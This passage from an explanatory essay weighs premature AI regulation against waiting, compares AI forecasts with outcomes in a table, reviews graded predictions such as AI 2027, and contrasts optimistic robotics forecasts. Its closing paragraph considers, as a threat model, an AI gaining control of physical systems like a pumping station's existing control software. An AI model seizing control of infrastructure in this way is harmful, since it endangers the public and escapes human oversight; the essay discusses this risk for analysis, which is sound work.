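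The AI Futures Project lists problems that earlier generations could have reduced with little effort, such as antibiotic resistance caused by doctors prescribing the drugs too freely. But premature rules also have drawbacks, which can be hard to see. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a law written early may fix categories that soon stop making sense, such as treating every use of AI in insurance as high-risk when some systems only read scanned forms. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't apply to laws about harms AI is already causing.

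### The record of forecasts

It is safe to wait only if people will see the danger coming. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The general public and "superforecasters", people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

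| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
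| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but he still gave it only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He thinks one of his mistakes was assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would partly slow down again.

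The very bold forecasts in the AI 2027 scenario did rather well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They were grading their own forecasts, and the similar figure that Todd quotes, 70–90%, comes from the same group. The scenario's robot factories don't appear until 2028, so these results don't test its physical predictions.

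AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. By August, it had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses. This is weak evidence, since the site is anonymous, deliberately collects the loudest claims, and had settled only five. Still, three of the four misses were about AI taking over people's work: that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Hinton made the prediction about radiologists and has since withdrawn it. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when he made it.

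Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate how well AI would do in tests and to overestimate how soon it would replace people. Todd doesn't dispute the second point. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one.

### Do machines follow the same pattern?

The most famous forecasting errors about physical machines have mostly been too optimistic. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but there were none. Two prominent cases are not a systematic count, but they fit Lee's experience with delivery robots. Moving every robotics forecast a few years earlier because of Todd's results would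 be a mistake.

The results do carry over to the software inside the machines. GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessor with the same simulated robot arms. The results also carry over to hacking, where the AI Security Institute twice found that it had underestimated the pace of progress.

For the first premise, which forecasting record is relevant depends on how an AI would gain control of a physical system. If this would require millions of new robots, the relevant record is the one for hardware, which usually takes longer to arrive than enthusiasts expect and so gives people more time. But a pumping station that already has an industrial control system needs no new hardware. Its owner could install an AI agent in an afternoon, or an intruder could break in overnight, and forecasts of that kind of ability have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.
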